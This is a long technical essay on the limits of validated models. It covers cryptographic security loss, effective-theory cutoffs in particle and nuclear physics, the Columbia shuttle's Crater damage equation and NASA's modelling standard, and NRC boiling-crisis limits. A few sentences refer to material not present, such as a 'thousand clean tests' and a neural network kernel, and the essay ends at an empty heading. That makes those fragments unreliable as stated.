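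For the scheme with a loss of 2^40, "provably 128-bit secure" would therefore be wrong, because it leaves out the loss and presents an estimate as part of the proof. An accurate version would be: "If solving the underlying problem takes at least 2^128 operations, as the best attacks known in December 2026 suggest, then breaking our scheme takes at least 2^88 operations. This covers only attacks of the type defined in the proof." Anyone can update this claim when the estimate changes. If a new attack halved the problem's hardness from 128 to 64 bits, as happened to HAWK's effective key size, the guarantee would fall to 2^24 operations, about 17 million, which a phone can perform in less than a second.

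## Effective theories in particle physics: publishing the energy at which a theory stops working

Particle physicists often use approximate theories whose errors grow with energy in a known way, which makes them easier to foresee than a new attack that weakens a cryptographic guarantee. An *effective field theory* includes only the particles light enough to appear at the energies of interest, and represents the effects of heavier ones as extra interactions among the light ones. The theory's *cutoff* is the energy at which this approximation fails. Physicists who know the cutoff can publish it with their results and estimate the error at any energy below it.

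### Fermi's theory of weak decay

In the 1930s, Enrico Fermi explained radioactive beta decay with a *contact interaction*, in which four particles meet at a single point. The same theory describes the decay of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Physicists now know that the particles do not meet at a point but exchange a W boson, which has a mass M of 80.4 GeV. (Particle physicists give masses and momenta in units of energy. A proton has a mass of about 0.94 GeV.) If the W carries momentum q, the full theory contains the factor

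1/(M² − q²) = (1/M²) × (1 + q²/M² + q⁴/M⁴ + …).

Fermi's theory keeps only the first term, 1/M². Physicists call this *truncation*.

The truncated factor is too small by a fraction q²/M² of the full one. In muon decay, q cannot exceed the muon's mass of 0.106 GeV, so the error is at most about 2 in a million. At 40 GeV the error is 25 percent. Near 80 GeV, the energy is enough to make a real W boson, and Fermi's theory fails completely because it contains no such particle. The ratio q²/M² is an expansion parameter, so including the next term reduces the error to the square of the ratio, or about 6 percent at 40 GeV.

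This calculation requires M, which Fermi did not know. Decay rates determine only the strength of the contact interaction, and a heavy particle that interacts strongly can produce the same value as a lighter one that interacts weakly. For muon decay, the measured strength corresponds to an energy of about 290 GeV, more than three times the mass of the W. Using that figure as the cutoff would have meant trusting the theory far above the energy at which it fails.

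### Dark-matter limits above the cutoff

The same problem arose in searches for dark matter at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons. Dark-matter particles would leave the detectors unseen, so experimenters look for collisions that produce a single jet of particles with nothing visible to balance its momentum. Early searches found no sign of dark matter. To express this as a limit, physicists assumed a contact interaction of strength 1/Λ² between dark matter and quarks, the constituents of protons, and reported the smallest Λ consistent with seeing no signal.

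A contact theory covers many possible *mediators*, the heavy particles that would carry the interaction as the W does in muon decay. It also lets physicists compare results from the LHC with those from underground detectors, where dark matter would strike atomic nuclei. In those detectors q is only tens of millionths of a GeV, so the approximation is excellent.

At the LHC, q is much larger. Busoni, De Simone and colleagues estimated in *On the Validity of the Effective Field Theory for Dark Matter Searches* (2013) that its typical value is always above about 500 GeV. The validity check in common use was far too weak for such energies. ATLAS, for instance, required only that Λ exceed the dark-matter mass divided by 4π. For 400 GeV particles, this set a minimum Λ of 32 GeV, although producing a pair of them requires a q of at least 800 GeV.

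Busoni and colleagues calculated what fraction of the contact theory's predicted events have q below Λ. The table shows values from their fitted formula, which is accurate to about 15 percent, for proton collisions at 8 TeV (8,000 GeV).

| Λ | Valid share, dark matter of 10 GeV | Valid share, dark matter of 400 GeV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TeV | 52% | 7% |
| 1.5 TeV | 79% | 46% |
| 2 TeV | 90% | 80% |

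At a Λ of 1 TeV, about half of the predicted signal for light dark matter, and almost all of it for heavy dark matter, comes from collisions that the theory cannot describe. Both shares are much larger than the uncertainty of roughly 10 percent in the experiments' measured rate of such events.

The shares depend on an assumption about the cutoff. The mediator's mass is Λ√(g₁g₂), where g₁ and g₂ measure how strongly the mediator interacts with quarks and with dark matter. If both are 1, the mass equals Λ, as the table assumes. If both are near 4π, about the largest value for which the usual calculations work, the mass is over 12 times Λ and many more events are valid. Weaker interactions make the valid share smaller. Busoni and colleagues therefore advise some caution about the exact percentages.

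### Dropping events or adding the missing particle

Physicists also use "truncation" to mean removing every simulated event with q above the cutoff from the predicted signal, so that the search's result does not rely on events that the theory cannot predict.

For example, suppose that a search using all the simulated events rules out every Λ below 1.2 TeV. The predicted number of events is proportional to 1/Λ⁴, and truncation multiplies it by the share of events for which the theory is valid. For dark matter of 10 GeV, the limit falls from 1.2 to about 1.03 TeV. For dark matter of 400 GeV, the limit disappears, because the valid share is small when Λ is low and the signal is weak when Λ is high, so the truncated signal never exceeds about 21 percent of the smallest signal the search could have detected. In a sequel with the same title, Busoni, De Simone and colleagues (2014) applied the validity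 conditions to the published limits for a longer list of contact interactions and found that the limits weakened.

An accurate report of the example would read, "We assume that the mediator's mass equals Λ and count only simulated events with q below Λ. We exclude Λ up to 1.03 TeV for dark matter of 10 GeV, but set no limit for dark matter of 400 GeV."

The other option is a *simplified model*, which includes the mediator as a particle. Its predictions remain meaningful when q reaches the mediator's mass. In Busoni and colleagues' example, it often predicted many more events than the contact theory, because collisions with q close to the mediator's mass produce dark matter very efficiently. The two predictions became similar only when Λ was at least a few TeV. The contact theory can therefore also make a search look weaker than it is.

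In 2015, a forum set up by ATLAS and CMS, the LHC's two largest experiments, published benchmark models for the collider's second run. *Simplified Models vs. Effective Field Theory Approaches in Dark Matter Searches* (2016) reviews the two approaches. A simplified model needs more inputs because the mediator's mass and its two interaction strengths replace the single number Λ. A limit from such a model applies only to the type of mediator in that model.

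### Why there is no agreed rule

Physicists still use contact theories at the LHC to look for signs of particles too heavy to produce. The most common one adds contact interactions to the Standard Model, the established theory of the known particles. The LHC EFT WG, a working group of experimenters and theorists, is meant to recommend how experiments should use such theories, but it has not managed to do so for truncation. Its note *Truncation, validity, uncertainties* (2022) collects members' proposals but reports no consensus and makes no recommendation. Durieux (2025), in *SMEFT news*, a talk at CERN that November, still found no consensus. The agenda for *Truncation* (2025), the group's session at CERN in December, included the question of what the group could usefully do next.

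Physicists disagree over whether to add a theoretical uncertainty for the omitted terms. The leading effects of the new interactions shrink as 1/Λ² and the next ones as 1/Λ⁴. Part of the 1/Λ⁴ contribution can be calculated by squaring the leading effects, but the rest depends on further interactions of unknown strength. CERN's *Note on truncation, validity and uncertainties*, a set of slides from a 2021 meeting, lists two proposals against adding an uncertainty and one in favour. According to the slides, estimating the omitted terms requires an assumption, whereas the group wanted results that did not depend on particular models.

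But those who leave out the uncertainty are also making an assumption, because they treat the omitted terms as negligible. Chang, Luty and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying EFT Uncertainties in LHC Searches*, argue that a truncated theory predicts nothing unless its users assume something about the terms they dropped. In a simplified test case, they compared a contact theory with a full theory containing a heavy particle of mass M. The contact theory gave the stronger limit, although a model-independent limit should be the weaker one because it has to allow for more possibilities. The difference became small only when M was above about 5 TeV.

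ATLAS and CMS have dealt with the problem by *clipping*, which means discarding data above a chosen energy. Detectors do not measure q directly, and a low-momentum jet can come from a high-q collision, so some invalid events remain. Clipping also treats the theory as exact just below the chosen energy. Chang and colleagues found that clipped limits could still be too strong if the clipping energy equalled M. In their test case q² is negative, so the full theory's factor is 1/(M² + |q²|), and the contact theory's factor is already twice the full one when |q²| reaches M².

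They propose publishing limits as a function of an assumed M. Below M, the omitted terms get unknown coefficients of ordinary size, multiplied by powers of the ratio of energy to M. Above M, the prediction becomes so flexible that the data there hardly affect the limit. With this method, the limit was weaker than the full theory's for every M, as it should be.

Assi, Martin and Shepherd (2026), in *EFT Validity and Truncation Uncertainty from few Nuisance Parameters*, avoid choosing M. They keep the calculable square in the prediction and use its size and shape to estimate the rest of the 1/Λ⁴ contribution. They assume that the unknown terms vary with energy much as the square does. They tested the method on three processes for which the full contribution was available, and the uncertainty band covered it each time. They also report that many current analyses include the square but assign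 no uncertainty to the missing terms.

Another approach is to calculate the next order and compare it with the leading one in each range of the data. *Probing EFT breakdown in the tails of $W^+ W^-$ observables* (2026) treats this as the most robust test of validity and uses it to judge a form of clipping applied only to the simulation. The comparison requires choosing which higher-order interactions to include, so it doesn't settle the argument about assumptions either.

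### Error bars from earlier terms

Nuclear physicists can often calculate several orders of the same theory, which gives them more evidence about the terms they leave out. Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory*, used this evidence to put probabilities on the truncation error. Their example was chiral effective field theory, which describes the forces between protons and neutrons. It writes the cross section, a measure of how likely a neutron and a proton are to scatter, as

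σ = σ₀ × (1 + c₂Q² + c₃Q³ + c₄Q⁴ + …),

where Q is the particles' momentum divided by a breakdown scale of about 600 MeV (0.6 GeV).

The method assumes that the coefficients, including the 1 at the start, are independent draws from one distribution whose width is unknown. If n coefficients are known, the next one is equally likely to hold any rank by size among all n + 1, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the largest. If the first omitted term dominates the error, a band as wide as the largest known coefficient times the next power of Q contains the true value with probability n/(n + 1).

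For a neutron beam of 96 MeV, Q is 0.354, and the predicted cross section up to the Q² term is 75.1 millibarns. The largest coefficient so far is 1, so the next term has a 2/3 probability of being at most about Q³ × σ₀, or 3.8 millibarns. The next order gives 78.3 millibarns, a change of 3.2, which is within that bound. The table compares the Q² prediction with those of later orders at all four energies that Furnstahl and colleagues studied.

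| Beam energy | Q | Prediction up to Q², with 68% band | Next order | Highest order calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MeV | 0.26 | 166.5 ± 4.4 | 167.0 | 167.5 |
| 96 MeV | 0.35 | 75.1 ± 3.8 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| 143 MeV | 0.43 | 49.1 ± 4.3 | 54.2 | 53.9 |
| 200 MeV | 0.51 | 35.9 ± 4.7 | 42.6 | 42.7 |

The next order falls outside the band at the two higher energies. In the published figures, 16 predictions can be checked this way, four orders at each of four energies. The next order falls inside the 68 percent band for 12 of them and inside the 95 percent band for 15, close to the expected 11 and 15. But even if the 16 results were independent, 12 successes would be consistent with a true coverage anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent. Results at neighbouring energies are not independent, so the evidence is weaker still. Furnstahl and colleagues concluded that some of their bands were probably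 too wide.

Melendez, Wesolowski and Furnstahl (2017), in *Bayesian truncation errors in chiral effective field theory*, say that nobody has a general proof that the coefficients are similar in size, so users have to check this in each application. The assumption fails for some versions of the theory. One setting, the regulator, controls how the calculation smooths out short-distance forces. With a smoother setting than the one in the table, the 200 MeV prediction up to Q³ is 25.0 millibarns, and the same formula gives a 95 percent band of ± 10.2. The next-order prediction is 38.6, which is outside that band. The smoothing had suppressed some terms and enlarged others, so the early coefficients were a poor guide to the later ones.

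Physicists can use the same comparison between orders to estimate an unknown cutoff. If they assume a breakdown scale that is too high, Q is too small and the coefficients must grow from one order to the next to compensate. Ekström and Platter (2024), in *Quantifying the breakdown scale of pionless effective field theory*, applied this method to a simpler nuclear theory without pions, the particles that carry the nuclear force over the longest distances. That theory should fail at momenta near the pion's mass, 138 MeV. Their median estimate was 189 MeV, with a 68 percent interval from 133 to 233 MeV. A different assumption about the size of the coefficients lowered the median to 138 MeV. For one version of chiral theory, *Assessing Correlated Truncation Errors in Modern Nucleon-Nucleon Potentials* (2024) found a range of 500 to 700 MeV. A published cutoff may therefore need its own uncertainty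 range.

Ekström and Platter also checked their bands against the next order at 15 energies and found the coverage consistent with the stated probabilities. Such checks compare the theory with itself, so they would miss an error common to every order. In a separate test against measurements, the pionless predictions matched experimental cross sections well up to a momentum of about 50 MeV at one order and 100 MeV at the next.

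Recent papers report failed checks and extra conditions along with their uncertainty bands. *Bayesian analysis of proton-proton fusion in chiral effective field theory* (2026) studies the reaction that starts fusion in the Sun, and in one of its tests only the highest order was compatible with the error model at the 95 percent level. *Antinucleon--nucleon interaction at next-to-next-to-leading order in covariant chiral effective field theory* (2026) describes its 68 percent intervals as "conditional EFT truncation estimates", because the lowest order treats part of the interaction differently from the higher ones.

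### A simpler test for gases

The standard equations of fluid flow treat a gas as continuous, which is accurate if its molecules collide with each other much more often than with the walls. Engineers can test this without a series of corrections by using the *Knudsen number*, which is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions divided by the size of the channel or object. In air at room temperature and pressure, the average distance between collisions is about 68 nanometres (nm), which gives the channel widths in the table.

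| Knudsen number | Regime | Channel width in ordinary air |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | Continuous flow, standard equations | 68,000 nm or more |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | Slip flow, in which gas slides along the walls | 680 to 68,000 nm |
| 0.1 to 10 | Transitional | 6.8 to 680 nm |
| Above 10 | Free molecular flow, mostly collisions with walls | Below 6.8 nm |

The thresholds are conventions, since the equations lose accuracy gradually. But an engineer can calculate the number before building anything and recalculate it during operation from a pressure gauge reading. In a pipe one centimetre wide, the number is 0.0000068 at normal pressure. If a pump reduces the pressure in the same pipe to a millionth of that, the number rises to 6.8 and the standard equations no longer apply. Depth divided by width is a similar number for the random variation in a neural network's kernel.

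### What has to shrink

These tests work only if the neglected effects are known to shrink with a measurable quantity. For a gas, both lengths are measurable. For Fermi's theory, the quantity is q²/M², which became fully measurable once physicists found the W. In the LHC searches, q was not measured directly and the mediator mass was unknown, so their limits depend on an assumed cutoff.

A small expansion parameter also doesn't bound effects outside the expansion. If muons sometimes decayed into an unknown light particle, the resulting error would not shrink with q²/M². Fermi's theory could then be wrong by far more than 2 in a million at an energy where the formula predicts almost no error. AI developers who face a distribution shift are usually in a worse position, because they may be able to measure the shift but rarely have a theory of how the failure rate depends on it.

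## The Columbia accident: a damage model used on debris 400 times too large

Particle physicists can estimate how an effective theory's error grows as the energy approaches the theory's cutoff, but an equation fitted to test results usually comes with no estimate of its error outside the tested range. In January 2003, engineers used such an equation, called Crater, to judge whether the space shuttle Columbia could return safely after foam hit its wing, and they concluded that it could. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

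### The equation and its tested range

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January, a large piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Tiles protected the underside of the wing from the heat of re-entry, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon protected its leading edge. The launch cameras did not show exactly where the foam hit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes what the engineers did next. Working from the launch footage, Boeing analysts estimated the foam's size, its speed and its angle of impact, which they put at less than 20 degrees. They then used Crater to predict the damage to the tiles. The original equation dated from 1966, when engineers on the Apollo programme needed to assess damage from tiny meteoroids. Others adapted it for shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. It gives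 the depth of penetration as

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6)).

Here L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the foam, V is the perpendicular component of its velocity, and V* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's compressive strength and density. The number 0.0195 is an empirical constant.

The table combines the main entries from two tables in which the Board compared Crater's limits with the Columbia analysis.

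| Quantity | Tested or applicable range | Columbia analysis | In range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter (L/d) | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 | Yes |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 | Yes |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches | No |
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches | No |
| Tile material | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 | Partly |

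The debris volume of 1,200 cubic inches is 400 times that of the largest test projectile. During the mission, the engineers used an upper estimate of 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the projectile's volume.

The debris would have passed a check on speed, density and L/d alone. L/d is especially uninformative about size because it does not change with scale. A cylinder 6 inches wide and 20 inches long has the same ratio as one 0.6 inches wide and 2 inches long, which has a thousandth of the volume and is well within the tested sizes.

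A check on diameter would have caught the problem here, but it would not catch every such problem. A foam cylinder 2 inches wide and 40 inches long has an L/d of 20, so at a suitable density and speed it passes all four checks on the equation's inputs. Its volume is about 126 cubic inches, 42 times that of the largest test projectile. Each input is within its range, but nobody had tested anything like the combination.

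The equation gives an answer for debris of any size. With everything else equal, it predicts that a cylinder 6 inches wide and 20 inches long will penetrate about 11 times as deep as the largest test cylinder, which was 3/8 of an inch wide and 3 inches long. Most of that increase comes from the assumption that depth is proportional to diameter, which no test had checked for large pieces.

According to the Board, nobody tested larger debris because engineers did not believe it could ever hit the shuttle. But the same part of the tank had lost a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches in 1983 and one of about 26 by 10 inches in 1992. The 1992 flight returned with the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. When engineers tested foam again in 1999, they still used projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches. Three months before Columbia's last launch, another flight lost a piece of 240 cubic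 inches. NASA therefore had evidence long before the accident that Crater might be applied to debris far larger than it had been validated for.

### Why the engineers discounted the prediction

Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the thickness of the tile. That would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry, which could have burned through it. The engineers did not accept this result.

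Their first reason was that Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in tests with small projectiles, so they regarded it as conservative. But those tests showed that it was conservative only for projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. For a piece 400 times as large, the engineers didn't know whether Crater would overestimate or underestimate the damage, or by how much.

For example, suppose that Crater predicts twice the true depth for foam 1 inch in diameter, and that its prediction grows in proportion to the diameter while the true depth grows as the diameter to the power 1.5. The prediction would then be correct at 4 inches and about 18 percent too low at 6 inches. Tests at small diameters could have warned of this, because the ratio of predicted to true depth would already fall from 2.8 at half an inch to 2 at one inch. Anyone relying on a model's conservatism should therefore check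 whether the margin shrinks towards the edge of the tested range. Even a steady margin within that range would not prove that the margin holds far beyond it.

The engineers also used Crater selectively. If the equation was reliable enough at this size for its conservatism to carry over, its prediction of a hole through the tile was a serious warning. Otherwise, it gave no information about the damage, and the engineers needed other evidence to call the wing safe.

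Their second reason was that the equation ignores the lower layer of each tile, which is denser and much stronger than the fragile outer part. Including this layer would reduce the predicted depth, but the engineers relied on judgement to decide that it would stop the foam. In Crater, depth falls only as the fourth root of the tile's strength and the sixth root of its density, so halving the depth would take a material 16 times as strong or 64 times as dense.

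The engineers may still have been right about the tiles. After the accident, investigators fired foam at tiles on a landing-gear door and found insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees. A model can be conservative outside its tested range, just as a network can converge at widths no theorem covers. But the engineers did not have these foam tests during the flight, so they could not have known whether they were right about the tiles.

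### From ice to foam on the leading edge

For the leading edge, the engineers used a similar equation from 1984. Its developers had tested it with ice projectiles 0.875 inches wide and 3.75 inches long. They considered ice the only realistic threat to the panels. According to the equation, an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel.

A separate analysis of the foam's path produced 15 possible strike regions and angles. Only one was on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not penetrate the panels there at angles of up to 21 degrees. This raised the limit just enough to cover the only scenario that had exceeded it. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but the team did no other analysis of the panels.

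The argument allowed for the foam's lower density but not for its size. Ice is about 24 times as dense as this foam, but the piece of foam had more than 500 times the volume of the ice projectile. So the foam weighed about 1.67 pounds, while the ice weighed less than a tenth of a pound.

Investigators later tested how much damage such a piece could do by using a gas gun to fire a 1.67-pound block of foam, at 777 feet per second, at leading-edge panel 8 from another shuttle, Atlantis. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that the block made a hole of about 16 by 17 inches. The wreckage and sensor data indicated a breach in the same panel on Columbia's left wing. An earlier shot at panel 6 had only cracked it.

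The block hit panel 8 at 25.1 degrees, partly because the testers allowed for the foam's spin. The test therefore did not directly refute the 21-degree limit, but it showed that the long-standing belief behind that limit, that foam was no threat to the panels, was wrong.

### How the warning disappeared

The engineers knew that the foam was far larger than the debris used to test Crater. The analyst who ran the program had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but did not consult Boeing's more experienced Crater team in California. The engineers also asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, since the danger depended on where the foam had struck, but managers refused. The Board later criticised the managers for expecting engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe.

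On the morning of 24 January, the engineers briefed the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support during flights. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that it was hundreds of times larger than anything in Crater's database. But one of their slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and the comparison of 1,920 cubic inches with 3 was on its last line. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, later suggested that the title should have said the data showed the models were irrelevant.

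An hour later, the manager summarised the briefing for the Mission Management Team, which decided how to respond. The briefing had lasted 40 minutes, but this discussion took about three, and the manager did not show the engineers' charts. The manager said that Crater was the official tool and that the foam's size, its angle and where it had hit were very uncertain. The analysis showed possible significant tile damage but no burn-through. The transcript contains no mention that the foam was far outside the range of Crater's tests.

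The manager's list therefore covered only uncertainty in the inputs. Engineers can account for this by running a model several times with different values, as they had done for five damage scenarios. But if the equation itself is wrong for large pieces of foam, all five answers may be wrong in the same direction. The team's leaders heard nothing that gave them reason to suspect this.

The chair asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and the manager said it would. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the foam strike. The night before, a flight director had told the crew by email that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

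### The standard NASA wrote afterwards

NASA responded with a general standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, first issued in permanent form in 2008. In *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues present Crater as a case study of why the standard was needed, and trace the standard's rules on a model's limits to the investigation's findings about the equation. The current version is Revision B, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). NASA (2026) approved a new handbook for it in February.

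Revision B requires developers to test each model against reality and record its *domain of validation*, the region that encloses all sets of inputs for which the results compare favourably with reference data. Because the definition refers to sets of inputs, it can exclude the 2-by-40-inch foam cylinder, but only if developers draw the region around the combinations they have tested. If they record a separate range for each input, the cylinder will still pass.

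Before using a model, analysts must compare the proposed use with the permitted ones. If they go outside the domain of validation, they must attach a warning to the results that names the limit, reports how far they exceeded it, and assesses the consequences. For Columbia, the warning could have read:

"We used Crater outside the range for which it was validated. The foam may be 640 times the volume of the largest test projectile, and we entered a diameter three times its upper limit. We do not know whether Crater overestimates or underestimates damage at this size. It predicts that the foam went all the way through the tile, and we have no test results that rule this out."

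The standard also requires analysts to tell decision makers about broken assumptions, unresolved defects and the qualifications of the people who ran the model. They must give the uncertainty as a number or a description, or state that they have no estimate. NASA also recommends including dissenting technical opinions. Under these rules, someone at the 24 January meeting would have had to mention the analyst's inexperience as well as the size of the foam.

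The standard permits using a model outside its tested range if the warning is attached, but nuclear regulators forbid this for some safety formulas. The more lenient rule is useful in an emergency, when an estimate from outside the tested range may be the only one available. Crater gave results quickly, while the more general computer codes available in 2003 would have taken time to calibrate. An estimate from outside the tested range can still be a good reason to look for more evidence.

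### Scoring credibility

Decision makers also receive scores from 0 to 4 for five aspects of how developers built the model and six aspects of how analysts used it. The table summarises the two aspects most relevant to Crater. In the last column, the verified range is the set of inputs for which the program solves its equations correctly, whether or not those equations describe reality.

| Score | Validation of the model | Match between this use and the model |
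|---|---|---|
| 4 | Agrees with the real system in its real environment, over the full operating range | Within the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| 3 | Agrees with the real system in a representative environment | Within the verified range, with minor differences from earlier uses |
| 2 | Agrees with a similar system on some important results | Within the limits at which the model functions, with moderate differences |
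| 1 | Sound concept that addresses the problem | Suitable type of model and assumptions, but a first use or a very different one |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

Crater might have scored 2 for validation because of its tests with small pieces of foam, but at most 1 for its match with the Columbia strike. An average would hide the second score, which is more important, and NASA advises against combining the scores.

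One weakness of the scale is that a use outside the domain of validation can still score 3 for the match if it is within the verified range and close to earlier uses. If analysts applied a model to slightly larger debris each time, every step could score 3, even once the debris was far larger than any in the model's tests. The separate warning would still be compulsory, but people may stop paying attention to a warning that appears on every report. NASA's managers had grown used to foam strikes in a similar way, as each safe landing made the next strike seem more acceptable.

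The standard does not set a minimum score either. Each project chooses its own thresholds, reports any shortfall, and can adapt the requirements with approval from NASA's technical authorities. A manager can therefore accept the risk and go ahead even with a score of 0.

Evidence on whether the standard has improved decisions is harder to find than evidence of why NASA wrote it. Blattnig and colleagues, writing about the 2008 version, said that nobody had yet used its credibility scale and that experts had not agreed on how to make such assessments. They recommended that NASA collect data on the scale's effectiveness and the standard's cost, and build a database of how wrong models had been before engineers adjusted them to fit measurements. Revision B has since split the scale into separate scores for the model and its use, and turned several recommendations into requirements. These changes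 show that NASA still maintains the standard, but not that its managers make better decisions. The records the standard requires could help show whether they do, because NASA could count how often analysts attached an out-of-range warning and how often managers then asked for a test, a second model or a photograph like the one Columbia's engineers had wanted.

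## Reactor safety limits: a formula approved only for a stated range

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is stricter than NASA about using models outside their tested range. Reactor companies use formulas to show that water will keep nuclear fuel cool. The NRC approves each formula for a published range of conditions, and a company that needs a wider range must first provide new evidence.

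### When boiling stops cooling the fuel

In a pressurised-water reactor, pumps push high-pressure water past thousands of thin fuel rods. Small bubbles form on the hottest rods and cool them very well by carrying heat away and stirring the water. But if the heat flux (the rate at which heat leaves each unit of a rod's surface area) becomes too high, vapour covers the surface and keeps the water off it. The fuel keeps producing heat at nearly the same rate, so the surface temperature jumps, and the metal may weaken or melt. The heat flux at which this boiling crisis starts is the *critical heat flux*.

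Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, describe how NRC staff judge formulas that predict the critical boiling transition. Nobody fully understands what causes this transition, although the leading explanation is that bubbles crowd together. Modelers use physics to guide the form of a formula but get its coefficients from experiments, so Kaizer and colleagues warn against using it outside the range of the test data.

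The experiments use electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. *AP600 Low Flow Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Test Data Analysis* (Olson, Smith and Sung, 1995) describes tests on bundles of 25 rods. The testers held the pressure, flow and water temperature constant and raised the power in small steps until the temperature reading from a sensor in one rod jumped by about 30 °F (17 °C).

Reactor analysts calculate the *departure from nucleate boiling ratio* (DNBR), the predicted critical heat flux divided by the actual heat flux. The formula predicts a crisis when the DNBR falls to 1. If the formula predicts a crisis at 1.5 megawatts per square metre and the rod gives off 1.0, the DNBR is 1.5.

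The crisis could start at many places in a test bundle. In an example from Kaizer and colleagues, 25 rods have 36 water channels between and around them, and the computer divides each channel into 48 heights. The formula therefore makes 1,728 predictions, but the test gives only one measured value. Analysts usually compare that value with the prediction at the point with the lowest DNBR, even if the crisis started somewhere else. They will also have to rely on the lowest DNBR in a reactor, because nobody knows in advance where the crisis will start. The comparison therefore measures the error of the whole procedure they will use there.

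### From scatter to a limit

If the formula were perfect, any DNBR above 1 would be safe. To allow for its errors, engineers divide the measured critical flux by the predicted one for each test. Suppose about 500 tests give normally distributed ratios with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.07.

In a normal distribution, 95 percent of values lie above the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations. But the engineers estimate the mean and standard deviation from their tests, so they use a larger multiplier, which is about 1.763 for 500 tests. They calculate 1.00 − 1.763 × 0.07 = 0.877. In 95 percent of such sets of tests, at least 95 percent of all ratios will lie above a value calculated this way. The limit on the DNBR is 1/0.877, or about 1.14.

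At a DNBR of 1.14, the actual heat flux is 0.877 times the predicted critical flux. A crisis happens only if the true critical flux is lower than the actual flux, which has a probability of at most 5 percent. Engineers call this a *95/95 limit*. The first 95 is the percent probability that the rod avoids a crisis, and the second is the percent confidence that the limit derived from the tests is not too low.

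Fewer tests mean a higher limit. Olson and colleagues used a multiplier of 2.03 for 58 tests, which would raise the limit in this example to 1.17. With unlimited tests, it would be 1.13. The 95/95 limit therefore includes a margin for having only a finite number of tests.

The calculation changes if the ratios do not follow a normal distribution. With 59 independent tests, engineers can use the lowest ratio. The chance that all 59 ratios are above the 5th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent. This is the same reasoning as for the thousand clean tests.

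The 5 percent chance of a crisis applies only to the hottest rod when the DNBR is exactly at the limit, and a crisis does not always damage the rod. At a DNBR of 1.3, the chance in this example would be about 0.05 percent. That figure assumes that the normal distribution still holds 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, where 500 tests provide almost no evidence.

### The range published with the formula

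ABB Combustion Engineering's *ABB Critical Heat Flux Correlations for PWR Fuel* (1999) introduced the ABB-NV formula, with a limit of 1.13. The abstract gives the range of conditions next to the limit. Westinghouse later extended the formula to part of its own fuel, as Joffre, Kapoor and colleagues (2008) describe in *Extended Application of ABB-NV Correlation and Modified ABB-NV Correlation WLOP*. The table shows both ranges.

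| Quantity | Range in 1999 | Range in the 2008 extension |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure (pounds per square inch, psia) | 1,750 to 2,415 | 1,750 to 2,415 |
| Local flow (million pounds per hour per square foot) | 0.8 to 3.16 | 0.8 to 3.16 |
| Local quality (share of steam by mass, negative if the water is below boiling point) | −0.14 to 0.22 | Up to 0.22 |
| Heated length of rod below the point (inches) | 48 to 150 | 48 to 150 |
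| Distance from the supporting grid below (inches) | 8 to 18.86 | 7.3 to 24 |
| Heated diameter ratio (compares a standard water channel with the one at this point) | 0.679 to 1.08 | 0.679 to 1.08 |

Sung, Joffre and Hilton (2004), in *Qualification of ABB Critical Heat Flux Correlations with VIPRE-01 Code*, list the conditions that came with the original approval:

- The limit may not be lower than 1.13.
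- Analysts must use the formula with named computer programs.
- They must apply a specified correction for uneven heating along the rod.
- All six quantities must stay within the published range.
- The formula covers only Combustion Engineering fuel, analysed with methods that the NRC has approved.
- Any other organisation that takes over the method must follow NRC guidance on qualifying its staff to use it.

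The condition about computer programs matters because two of the inputs, local flow and local quality, are hard to measure inside a bundle. A program calculates them from the measured pressure, temperature, flow and power, so the choice of program can change whether a test counts as inside the published range. When Westinghouse wanted to replace the program TORC with VIPRE-01, it recalculated every test, and the number inside the range rose from 715 to 718.

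Of those 718 tests, 19 had a measured-to-predicted ratio below 0.885, the value that corresponds to a DNBR of 1.13. That is 2.6 percent, well under the permitted 5 percent. One reason for the difference is that ABB Combustion Engineering tested statistically whether results from different bundles could be pooled, and then took the highest limit that any group required. AI developers could do the same with benchmark questions that come in clusters.

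The 2008 extension also shows one way to handle an input below the approved range. Part of the Westinghouse fuel has less than 30 inches of heated rod below it, but the formula's minimum is 48 inches, so analysts enter 48. The NRC accepts this as conservative. Replacing an out-of-range input with the nearest permitted value is safe only if analysts know the direction of the resulting error.

A company could word its claim like this: "For the approved fuel, if VIPRE-01 with ABB-NV calculates a DNBR of at least 1.13 for the hottest rod, the probability that this rod avoids a boiling crisis is at least 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. We make this claim, or any other based on ABB-NV, only when all six quantities are within their published ranges."

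### Flow below the range: the AP600 tests

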